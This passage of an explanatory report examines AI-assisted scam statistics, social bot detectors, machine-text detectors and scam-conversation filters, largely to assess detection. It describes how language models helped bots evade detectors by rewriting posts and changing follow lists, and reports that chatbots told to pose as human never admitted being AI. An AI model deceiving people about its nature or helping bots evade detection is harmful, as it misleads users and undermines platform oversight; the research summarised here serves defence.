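| All complaints | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Romance scam victims who mentioned AI lost less on average, although romance scams would be a natural place to see an effect if AI made scammers better at extracting money. But the table depends on what victims noticed. A clumsy deepfake is easier to recognise than a well-translated text message, so the AI-related complaints may overrepresent scams in which the AI worked badly.

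The FBI believes that many victims don't realise AI was involved, citing the gap between the $632 million in investment losses with a reported link to AI and the $8.6 billion total for investment fraud. The FBI is probably right, given how routinely scam workers use ChatGPT, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because it would also exist if most of the scams had used no AI.

Even perfect labelling would show only how often scammers used AI. Suppose a worker who used to write his own messages starts polishing them with a chatbot and takes as much money as before. All of his victims' losses would now be labelled AI-related, although AI had caused none of them. Measuring AI's effect requires knowing how much scammers would have taken without it.

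The long-term trend cannot replace that comparison, because fraud was already growing rapidly before scammers had chatbots. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. They rose by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years, though the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest in dollars, at more than $4 billion each.

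Many other things can change the totals. Scam operations can recruit more workers, cryptocurrency prices can rise, and victims can become more willing to report. Cheap software without AI can also help scammers. Burns Koven describes a Chinese-language kit called Lighthouse, with hundreds of templates for fake websites, whose users created about 200,000 sites in 20 days. Changes in record-keeping can also make crime appear to surge. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, probably more because of changes in reporting than because of an increase in phishing.

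Blockchain totals have similar problems, and the total for a given year also rises as analysts discover more of the scammers' accounts. By the time of the testimony, Chainalysis had identified at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency scam payments for 2025, and it projected that the figure would exceed $17 billion as it found more accounts.

Changes in the average loss offer a little more evidence of how scams are growing. Complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025, but losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%, to roughly $117,000. This could be because cheaper conversations made it worthwhile to pursue people with less money, but it could also be because more people with small losses decided to complain, or because victims were stopping payments sooner. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its campaign against these scams, has reduced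 potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

Among people aged 60 and over, by contrast, complaints about all kinds of investment fraud rose by 79% in 2025, while the average loss rose from about $194,000 to $208,000. Nearly all of the growth in their total losses came from an increase in the number of victims. This would be expected if scammers had learned to hold more conversations at once, whether or not they used a language model.

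## How bot detectors work and how accurate they are against model-driven accounts

Bot detectors are programs that use an account's visible information to estimate how likely it is that software runs the account. The best published result on model-driven accounts is above 98% accuracy. But half the accounts in that test were bots, all from a single botnet discovered in 2023, so the same detector could do much worse on a live platform.

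### Four kinds of evidence

An account's profile is the easiest evidence to collect. It includes the account's creation date, follower and post counts, biography, and details such as whether the owner ever replaced the default picture.

Earlier detectors searched text for repeated phrases, while those aimed at model-driven accounts look for signs of machine writing. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) runs each account's tweets through two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote them, and uses the average, spread and extremes of their estimates as evidence. *LLM-BotGuard* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also measures punctuation, vocabulary and emotion. People tend to express more anger and frustration than bots do, according to *New model accurately detects AI text* (2025), an announcement by Auckland University of Technology. *BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025)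 converts tweets into diagrams of their meaning, because a model's sentences may be structured differently from a person's even when they make the same point.

Timing evidence covers how often an account posts and the order of its actions. Wang and colleagues wrote each account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, then compressed the string as a computer would a file. A bot that follows a routine produces something like OPROPROPR, which shrinks a lot. A person's history is usually less regular, so it shrinks less. This method leaves out the times of the actions, so it would miss the rapid bursts of replies that the giveaway bots on X sent.

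Network evidence is the record of who follows, replies to and reposts whom. Many recent detectors use a graph neural network, which describes each account with a list of numbers and combines it with the lists of connected accounts. An account with an ordinary profile can therefore look suspicious because of its contacts. But *LGB* (2024) found that many accounts on social networks have few or no connections. This method can't classify such accounts well, and a newly created bot is likely to be one of them.

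### From evidence to a score

To combine the evidence, developers start with accounts already labelled as bots or people. A program then searches for the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that Botometer used more than 1,000 features and a random forest. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which sorts accounts through a series of yes-or-no questions. Botometer bases an account's score on the trees' combined results.

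TRACE-Bot instead uses three neural networks. One processes the words in the profile, another processes the numerical evidence, and the third combines their results into a probability that the account is a bot.

The score leads to a decision only after somebody chooses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bots, but it also flags more people.

### Groups that act alike

Coordination detection compares accounts with each other instead of scoring them one at a time. The researcher chooses a type of behaviour, such as sharing links, reposting the same posts or being active at the same times. A program calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, connects the pairs that are unusually similar, and looks for clusters. This method doesn't need labelled examples, so in principle it can find new kinds of bot.

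The fox8 botnet shows why searching for coordination can work when scoring individual accounts fails. Yang and Menczer found that any given fox8 bot had a 0.2% chance of having replied to any other. Among nearly 8,000 other accounts that had posted the phrase "as an ai language model", the chance was 0.016%, about one-twelfth as high. No single reply between two bots would have looked odd. But Yang and Menczer made this comparison after finding the botnet through its links, so the comparison doesn't show how easily a search for coordination would have found the bots.

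Such searches can be very precise in one case, but they don't transfer well, because researchers define similarity differently each time. A search for shared links would miss bots that only like each other's posts. People also coordinate, as when political activists on Twitter used "follow trains", in which everyone on a list follows everyone else. Gallwitz and Kreil note that some accounts in Botometer's training data were labeled "bot" because they seemed to have taken part. Coordination is evidence of a common plan, which may be enough to expose a scam network, but it doesn't prove that software runs the accounts.

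### Why rare bots lead to false alarms

Suppose 5% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are bots, and a detector has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The detector flags 47,500 of the 50,000 bots and 19,000 of the 950,000 genuine accounts. Its precision is 47,500 ÷ 66,500, or 71%, so more than a quarter of the accounts it flags are genuine.

The general formula, with b as the base rate, is:

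precision = (b × recall) ÷ [b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate]

| Share of accounts that are bots | Recall | Bots flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 71% |
| 5% | 70% | 35,000 | 19,000 | 65% |
| 1% | 95% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |

The top row resembles a typical benchmark, with equal numbers of bots and people. The detector looks excellent there, but when only 1% of accounts are bots, about two-thirds of those it flags belong to people. To reach 90% precision at that rate, it could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine account in 1,000.

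Precision can also fall only slightly when a detector fails to catch new bots. If language models helped bots evade detection and recall fell from 95% to 70%, the number of missed bots would rise from 2,500 to 15,000, but precision would drop by only about six percentage points.

### Where the labels come from

Nobody outside a platform knows for certain which accounts are bots, so most researchers rely on human annotators' judgments. Annotators often agree but can still be wrong. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, cite evidence that people are more likely to label an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Annotators also have to label semi-automated and company accounts as either bot or human, though neither label may fit.

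Model-driven accounts are harder to label accurately. Yang and Menczer write that even experts couldn't easily identify the fox8 bots by examining them one at a time. If annotators label such an account "human", a detector trained on their labels learns to classify similar accounts as human, and a test that uses the same annotators' labels counts that mistake as a correct answer.

Hays and colleagues also showed that many public Twitter datasets make bot detection much easier than it is in practice. In one of the most popular, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy, almost as well as a deep neural network, and at least two different questions could do this. The genuine users in that dataset had all tweeted the word "earthquake", because the dataset's creators had taken them from a project about natural disasters. A detector could therefore score well by learning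 how the genuine users were selected, without learning much about bots.

Hays and colleagues found that a detector trained on one dataset usually didn't work on the others, as it would have if bots really were that simple. Detectors did poorly even when the researchers trained them on every dataset except one and tested them on the one left out. Adding more old datasets is therefore unlikely to prepare a detector for a new kind of bot.

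The largest group of "bots" in Botometer's 2019 training data consisted of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the researchers who collected those accounts had called them "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated.

### The dispute over Botometer

In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil, two critics of Botometer, found that it gave 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5, the most common threshold for calling an account a bot. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of people. Botometer still mistook many people in other groups for bots, including 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa. It also missed 61% of the bots in a public collection.

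Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts over three months. The accounts included politicians, openly declared bots and accounts from Botometer's own training data, which should have been relatively easy to classify. With the results weighted to represent a population with 15% bots, and a threshold of 0.76 taken from an earlier study of German politics, 59% of the accounts flagged as bots were bots (precision), and 20% of the bots were flagged (recall). For German politicians and a set of mostly English-language bots, the figures were 24% and 10%.

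The scores also changed from day to day. Of the newly collected declared bots, 27% scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another. A study that collected scores on a single day could therefore get a different result if repeated a week later.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the German study, which had reported that 9.9% of the political parties' Twitter followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold in May 2019, they got 51.8%. They then examined 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts by hand and found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate public opinion.

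That definition is narrower than Botometer's, which covers automation of any kind. Finding no bots in a sample of 109 is also compatible with up to about 3% of the flagged accounts, or several thousand, being bots. The inspection might have missed bots as convincing as fox8's. Still, most of the accounts clearly belonged to people, so 51.8% can't be a reasonable estimate.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above the threshold and found automation in only one account, which automatically reposted the politician's Facebook posts on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. The developers had a better defence against the criticism of fixed thresholds, because Botometer's website already advised against treating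 everything above an arbitrary score as a bot. The developers also released a new version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that it performed better overall, but they still saw problems with other languages and changing scores.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend that researchers who use the tool check a substantial sample of its results by hand, and check every account it flags if they want to report how many bots there are.

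### How many accounts are bots

Counting the flagged accounts gives the wrong answer unless the false positives happen to equal the missed bots. If researchers know the detector's error rates for the population they are studying, they can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the example with 5% bots and 95% recall, the detector flags 6.65% of accounts, and the formula corrects this to 5%. But if the false positive rate is really 4%, the same 6.65% implies that only 2.9% of accounts are bots, and if it is 6%, only 0.7%. When bots are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate greatly, and that rate varies widely between groups, as the experience with politicians and journalists shows.

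Wang and colleagues repeat a widely cited estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. Gallwitz and Kreil object that the 15% figure came from an early version of Botometer and was not checked by hand. Botometer later assumed the same 15% when calculating the probability that an account was automated, so its results can't independently confirm the estimate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also assumed 15%, and at that rate the error rates they found imply that 59% of the accounts flagged as bots really are bots. If only 5% of all accounts were bots, that share would fall to about 30%.

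During its dispute with Elon Musk, Twitter said that bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, rather than of all accounts. Musk said the share was much higher. Other studies count posts instead, and one attributed 19% of the tweets about the 2016 US election to bots. These numbers could differ without contradicting each other, because a few very active bots can write many posts.

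None of them shows how many accounts use language models. In 2023 Yang and Menczer believed such bots were still rare on Twitter, but they had no reliable way to count them.

### Language models as detectors and as disguises

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, tested language models that are now several generations old, both for detecting bots and for helping bots evade detection. For detection, they fine-tuned separate versions of ChatGPT on different kinds of evidence from 1,000 labelled accounts and combined their outputs by voting. The F1 score rose from 0.891 for the best earlier detector to 0.915 on TwiBot-20, a public dataset, and from 0.726 to 0.792 on TwiBot-22, a harder one. The main advantage may have been that ChatGPT needed far fewer examples than the older detectors, which had learned from about 8,000 accounts in TwiBot-20 and 700,000 in TwiBot-22.

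The trained ChatGPT was least accurate when it had only the text of an account's posts. On TwiBot-20, it classified 76.7% of accounts correctly from posts alone, 81.2% from profiles alone, 86.2% from both, and 89.0% when it also had information about the accounts' contacts.

Feng and colleagues then used language models to disguise the bots in TwiBot-20. Rewriting the posts lowered the accuracy of BotPercent, an older detector, from 75.5% to 64.9% in the worst case. The trained ChatGPT's accuracy fell less, from 89.9% to 85.0% at worst. GPT-4 rated the rewritten posts as mostly keeping their original content, so the bots could still have delivered their message.

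The largest loss came from having a model choose which accounts the bots should follow and unfollow, rather than from changes to their writing. The F1 score of BotRGCN, a network-based detector, fell from 0.766 to 0.539, a relative drop of 29.6%. Network evidence therefore shouldn't be assumed safe, because an operator can easily change whom a bot follows. But Feng and colleagues only edited recorded data, so they couldn't test whether the bots would have gained or lost followers, or whether the platform would have noticed the changes.

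The disguises also made the detectors' confidence less reliable. Even without them, the trained ChatGPT's stated probabilities differed from its actual success rate by about 20 percentage points on average, and the disguises widened that gap by more than a quarter. A moderator who reviewed only the most confident flags would therefore make more mistakes than the scores suggested. Feng and colleagues recommend using such detectors for a first screening and leaving the decision to people.

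### Detectors built for model-driven accounts

Newer detectors aim specifically at accounts that use language models, but researchers have very few real examples to test them on.

| Detector | Test data | Where the model-driven bots came from | Accuracy | Best competitor in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | Fox8-23 | Real botnet, found in 2023 | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| TRACE-Bot | BotSim-24 | Simulation | 97.5% | 97.0% |
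| BotDMM | TwiBot-20 with added AI text | Old bots with new text | 88.3% | 85.6% (LLM-BotGuard) |
| BotDMM | BotSim-24 | Simulation | 95.4% | 90.8% (LLM-BotGuard) |

Fox8-23 combines the 1,140 fox8 bots with 1,140 people from older datasets. BotSim-24 comes from the Reddit simulation by Qiao and colleagues.

For the other test, Duan and colleagues made their own model-driven accounts by replacing the tweets and biographies of 3,000 traditional bots from TwiBot-20 with text from AI agents on Chirper.ai. They also used a model to rearrange the accounts' contacts over time. BotDMM then had to distinguish people, traditional bots and model-driven bots, which is harder than choosing between two categories and partly explains the lower score.

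This construction made the labels certain, but the AI text came from a different platform and a later period than the rest of the tweets, so BotDMM may have learned to recognise Chirper.ai's topics and style. It might miss a bot that writes about the same subjects as its human neighbours.

The scores for LLM-BotGuard in the table come from the team that built BotDMM, which shares several members with the team behind LLM-BotGuard. In both tests, LLM-BotGuard did better than the older detectors, including BotMoE, which scored 84.0% and 89.7%. Weihua Li, who helped develop LLM-BotGuard, has warned that bots may start using strategies to avoid detection as language models improve.

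It is hard to say which of the three detectors is best, because Wang and colleagues didn't include BotDMM or LLM-BotGuard among the 11 detectors they compared theirs with, and results from different teams aren't comparable even on the same dataset. BotMoE correctly classified 89.7% of the BotSim-24 accounts in Duan and colleagues' test, but only 66.3% in Wang and colleagues' test. Differences in how the two teams set up the test and the software evidently changed accuracy by more than most of the improvements they report.

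Wang and colleagues list BotSim-24 as having 1,906 bots and 1,000 people, almost exactly the reverse of the numbers that Qiao and colleagues and the BotDMM team give. If the experiment also swapped the labels, TRACE-Bot's recall on that dataset would measure how well it recognised people.

### Whether the scores would hold on a live platform

TRACE-Bot's score on Fox8-23 is the only one in the table that comes from real model-driven accounts, but all those accounts belonged to one botnet. Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 60% of the data, including roughly 680 of the bots, and used 20% for the final test. The test therefore shows that the detector can find more members of a known botnet, but platforms also need to find unknown ones. Detectors can miss many more bots when they are unlike those in the training data. The detector trained on giveaway bots from X caught only a quarter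 of the fake support bots.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happened when TRACE-Bot saw only one kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts, replies and retweets only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Signs of machine writing only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

A detector using only profiles did as well as the full detector on the real botnet and better on the simulated one. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that profiles are strong evidence, but the profiles may differ because of how researchers assembled the datasets. Yang and Menczer took the human accounts in Fox8-23 from four collections years older than the botnet data. In BotSim-24, the bots have invented profiles and the people have real ones. Either difference could help a detector on these datasets but not on a live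 platform, where bots and people have profiles from the same period and an operator can copy or buy a real one.

The test set is also small. The published scores correspond to 456 accounts, with three bots missed and four people wrongly flagged. The best competitor made only two more mistakes. Four errors among 228 people give a false positive rate of 1.8%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 4.4%.

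If TRACE-Bot kept the same recall and false positive rate on a platform where 5% of accounts were bots, its precision would fall from 98% to about 75%. If 1% were bots, it would fall to about 36%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that unfamiliar bots are as easy to catch as fox8's.

In the closest thing to a live test, Yang and Menczer built a simple detector that averaged the scores OpenAI's text classifier gave to an account's tweets. It reached an F1 score of 0.84 on the Fox8-23 dataset. They then applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts from May 2023, and it flagged 815, or 41%. When they examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious, and even those showed no definite sign of using a language model.

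Many of the false alarms came from accounts with only one or two short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above the bot threshold. The people in the benchmark had posted enough to give a more reliable average, but a random sample of Twitter users includes many who hardly write anything. TRACE-Bot uses better text detectors and more kinds of evidence, so it might avoid this mistake, but nobody has published a comparable test of it on random accounts.

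### What fluent text doesn't hide

As bots write better, the evidence most likely to remain useful is whatever is hard for operators to fake. Posting at regular intervals will probably expose only careless operators. Account age is slightly better evidence, though old accounts are cheap to buy. Feng and colleagues showed that a model can rearrange even an account's following list, which looks harder to disguise.

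An operator has much less control over whether real people follow a bot or answer its posts. But a lack of followers or replies is poor evidence that a new account is a bot, because many real new users have no followers either.

Shared links and contact details are harder to give up, because the operator needs them to make money. To hide the connections between accounts, an operator would have to give each one its own links, contacts and followers, which would take away much of the saving from automation. A detector would still have trouble with someone who runs only five accounts, since five unrelated people can easily share a link by chance. Looking for these connections works best against the large networks that cheap text makes possible.

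### Testing without access to platform data

Yang and Menczer's study of fox8 depended on data from Twitter's API. Twitter had ended free access for researchers by the time they published, and they warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or find new model-driven bots. The loss of free access also limited Feng and colleagues to accounts from 2022 and earlier.

Even recent studies can rely on old data. Wang and colleagues published TRACE-Bot in 2026, but the real bots in their test date from 2023, before much more capable models and agents that run whole accounts. Independent researchers can therefore compare detectors on old data, but they can't easily find out whether any of them works on current bots.

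Many researchers now study bots in simulations, which avoids the ethical problem of releasing them on a public platform where they could deceive real users. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026), for example, feeds live posts from the social network Bluesky to AI agents inside a closed environment. The researchers know exactly which accounts are automated, but they have to decide how the bots behave, and a scammer's bots may behave differently.

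Platforms have more data than outside researchers, but Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their detection systems secret and may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots are on their sites. Outside checks have corrected mistakes before. Gallwitz and Kreil could challenge the German bot count because the API let them download more than half a million followers' accounts in 2019. They also asked other researchers for their lists of accounts counted as bots, but only one team shared its list.

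## Recognising machine-written posts and scam conversations

A person who gets a message from a stranger can't study the stranger's followers and posting history as a bot detector would, and has to rely mostly on the words. The person has to judge both whether a machine wrote the message and whether it is part of a fraud. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because people and machines both write fraudulent messages and both write legitimate ones.

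| | Honest | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A friend's birthday message | A script that a trafficked worker copies into a chat |
| Written by a model | A LinkedIn post that a job seeker had a chatbot write | A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist |

Many messages are also partly human-written and partly machine-written. If a scam worker drafts a message in Chinese and ChatGPT translates it, a detector could correctly classify the English version as machine-written, but the same is true of a message that an immigrant writes to a landlord in this way. Some of the workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues pasted lines from a script, which even a perfect detector of machine text would not flag.

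Among the trigger bots on X, an AI-text detector flagged fake support accounts about as often as accounts offering real services, so it did not help find the scams.

### How machine-text detectors work

Some detectors need no training examples. They use an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is, because models tend to use more predictable words than people do. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in a text with the alternatives a model predicts at each point. Binoculars uses two models, which helps it account for subjects that lead both people and models to use unusual wording. GECScore uses a model to correct the grammar and measures how much the text changes, since people usually make more mistakes than models do.

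Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. They are usually more accurate on text that resembles their examples, but can do much worse on anything else.

Short posts are difficult for both kinds of detector. A predictability score is an average over the words in a text, so a few unusual words can change a short post's score a lot. If each word varied independently, the random error would shrink with the square root of the number of words, so the score for a 10-word reply would be five times as noisy as the score for a 250-word essay.

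Paraphrasing replaces the word choices that a detector measures without changing the message. Translation mixes a person's ideas with a model's wording, and many detectors cover only a few languages. Text from new models is harder to detect because it may differ from the text a detector was trained on.

An operator can also fine-tune a model by training it further on chosen examples, such as real tweets. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), idealised detectors recognised all the text that ordinary models wrote when given only a topic. Their accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points on text from the most heavily fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. Operators who put in less effort are easier to catch. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found that posts written from simple prompts still differed consistently from real ones in grammar and meaning.

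### Training on imitations of real users

Researchers can prepare a detector for better bots by first building imitations of real users. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues collected discussions in 17 languages from 20 Reddit forums and 16 public Telegram chats. They chose users who had taken part in at least 15 discussions and divided each user's history by date. A language model used the older part to write a short description of the user. Another model then replied to a newer discussion at the point where the real user had replied.

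Each imitation therefore had a human counterpart with the same subject and language and roughly the same length. In half the cases, the researchers also gave the model five similar discussions from the user's past. They used two open-weight models, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 235 billion. They produced 263,594 pairs from 73,521 real messages by 6,326 users.

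The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written message higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. To test the detectors outside their training setting, the researchers used Fox8-23, a dataset of tweets from the fox8 botnet and from human accounts.

| Detector | Messages in the new dataset | Messages in Fox8-23 | Whole accounts in Fox8-23 |
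|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| GECScore | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other data | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the imitations | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| mBERT, trained on the imitations | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |

The detectors trained on the imitations did far better than the others on the new dataset, but on individual tweets from Fox8-23 they lost about half their advantage over guessing. Their performance recovered when the researchers averaged the scores for all an account's messages. With 20 messages per account, the mBERT detector reached about 0.97.

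Much of that recovery came from the averaging, which cancels out random errors. OSM-Det, which was not trained on the imitations, also rose from 0.620 to 0.861. Averaging can help a platform that holds an account's whole history, but not somebody judging a single reply.

Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that even the account scores may be too optimistic, because fox8 was an old and carelessly run botnet. They also warn against banning accounts automatically based on such scores.

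On the new dataset, the XLM-RoBERTa detector scored 0.990 on messages of more than 150 characters and 0.920 on those under 50. It did slightly worse on text from the larger model. When the imitating model was given the user's earlier discussions, the score fell from 0.986 to 0.953, which more than triples the chance of ranking a random pair of human and machine messages the wrong way round. The detector scored 0.733 on Chinese and above 0.93 on every other language.

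### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark could take some of the guesswork out of recognising machine-written text. The developer makes its model favour certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a program can detect. Detecting the pattern requires enough text, and Trokhymovych and colleagues include watermarking among the methods that do poorly on short text. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) also notes that stronger watermarks make the writing worse, and that malicious users can choose a model without one.

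Provenance labels record how a file was made. They are more useful for pictures than for chat messages, because the label is lost when text is copied. Even a watermark that nobody could remove wouldn't reliably identify scams, since it would mark a letter that an immigrant wrote to a landlord with a language model's help and miss a human-written script that a trafficked worker uses to deceive victims.

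### How well people do

People are poor at recognising machine-written posts, even when they know some are present. In an early experiment at the University of Notre Dame, 36 people took part in online discussions with 30 accounts run by GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The accounts used personas based on research into political bots. Participants correctly judged whether an account was human or a bot only 42% of the time.

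Radivojevic and colleagues then showed threads from that experiment to 1,095 other people, who picked out the replies they thought came from bots. They were also right 42% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so some of the clues people relied on were probably misleading. The human participants in those threads had been playing assigned personas, which may have made them seem less human. Readers felt less comfortable with posts they believed came from bots.

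The models in those discussions are long out of date, but newer studies haven't found people doing much better. In *When Detection Fails*, participants correctly classified 61.2% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from an ordinary model, and 53.9% when they came from a fine-tuned one. About 54% of the tweets were human-written, so participants in the second test could have done just as well by calling every tweet human. Participants expected machine-written tweets to be formal, grammatical, generic and full of emojis and hashtags, but an operator can change all of these traits.

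In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate news texts on two separate scales, one for whether a person or a machine wrote the text and one for whether the news was legitimate or fake. The participants couldn't reliably identify the machine-written texts from any of six models, one of them small enough to run on a home computer. People who said they knew the subject well judged more accurately. Accuracy fell after about 30 texts, but the average participant made only two judgments, so that finding must depend on a small number of people.

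Asking a suspicious account whether it is a bot may not help. Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as human, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers revealed that it came from an AI. The researchers suggest setting the other party a task that people do better than models, such as certain counting puzzles. These puzzles may stop working as models improve, and a human scammer would pass them.

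### What a message filter can see

A more direct way to look for fraud is to check what a message says rather than whether a machine wrote it. Chatbot developers often use moderation filters, which check each message for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each of four types, because their ethical rules didn't allow them to send real victims' conversations to outside companies. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before the extraction stage. Three experts checked 40% of them. If a filter flagged any message, the researchers counted the whole dialogue as flagged.

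| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three filters correctly identified any romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of them, but the researchers read the flagged dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, the filter had classified a friendly joke about the victim's awkwardness as harassment, which had nothing to do with the scam.

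The OpenAI and Google filters are built mainly to detect abuse and other harmful speech, which likely explains why they missed the tax scams too. Llama Guard 3 also has categories for non-violent crime and privacy, which a threatening demand for unpaid tax can trigger. A romance scammer's message asking how somebody slept fits none of these categories, and because honest partners send the same message, a filter strict enough to catch it would also flag most genuine relationships.

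The test doesn't show how the filters would have handled a request to invest, because the dialogues ended before reaching one. But in a real scam, the victim may trust the persona completely by the time the request comes. If a person takes over to ask for the investment, the company whose model built that trust may never see the request.

Ordinary language models also struggle to recognise a scam's opening message. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) collected 175,430 messaging scams that Reddit users had reported between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked several models to separate scam texts from harmless ones. The highest false positive rate was 60.2%, and the highest share of missed scams was 18.8%. The models did worst on scams that try to start a conversation, which made up half the collection. Those messages don't need a suspicious link, since their only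 purpose is to get a reply.

### Reading the whole conversation

A long conversation can contain enough weak evidence to justify a warning even if no single message does. Suppose a chat contains 20 small signs, such as a quick move to another app or an early mention of investing, and each is 1.3 times as common in scams as in honest chats. If the signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds of a scam by 1.3²⁰, or about 190. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 1 to 5. Real signs overlap, so the gain would be smaller, and a filter gets it only by combining evidence across messages.

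*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a scam detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. After the first three messages, a language model summarises the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and estimates the threat. It updates the summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat is high. Other parts of the system check links, phone numbers and the companies the sender claims to represent.

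The tests used 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 honest ones. They also used 83 real romance scam conversations, with a median length of 469 messages. All four methods below used the same large open-weight model.

| What the detector reads | Scams caught in the mixed set | False positive rate in the mixed set | Long romance scams caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | 25.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
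| The last six messages | 60.9% | 0% | 48.2% |
| The whole transcript at once | 96.9% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| A running summary | 98.4% | 2.7% | 100% |

The main improvement comes from using the whole conversation. The summary caught only two more scams in the mixed set than the full transcript did, which could easily be chance. However, the summary takes less processing and can give a warning during the chat. In the long romance scams, the first warning came after a median of six messages.

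Such an early warning would be valuable if the detector also avoided flagging honest strangers, but the romance collection contains only scams, so it can't be used to test this. A program that flagged every stranger claiming to be an army officer or a celebrity would also have done well on it. The mixed set does include honest conversations, but most came from public dialogue collections and didn't resemble the start of a scam.

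For a harder test, Adnan and colleagues wrote 76 honest conversations that open as scams often do, such as with a wrong number or a message from a recruiter. The detector wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6%, but with so few conversations the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%. If one chat in 100 were a scam, about seven in eight warnings would be wrong at a 6.6% false positive rate. The test covered eight types of honest conversation, but none was a genuine online romance, where a false warning might hurt most.

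An earlier test, *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), also had models classify entire conversations. The best of four safety models missed 4.5% of the scams in one dataset and had an F1 score of 0.90, which implies that about 15% of the conversations it flagged were not scams.

Recognising a scam is easier than telling when the scammer is about to ask for money. For *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned victims' reports to the US Better Business Bureau into 11,573 structured conversations. They then had programs predict, after each turn, whether the next one would bring the final demand for money or information. BERT, a small language model they had trained for the task, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for a program that only counted the turns so far. Four general-purpose language models without special training did worse than the turn counter, scoring between 0.63 and 0.70.

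When Sun and colleagues set each program to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, the first alert came on average only one to two turns before the final demand. The conversations were short, and language models had reconstructed them from the victims' accounts, so the timing may differ in a scam that lasts for months. The four general-purpose models are also older and weaker than the best available at the end of 2026.

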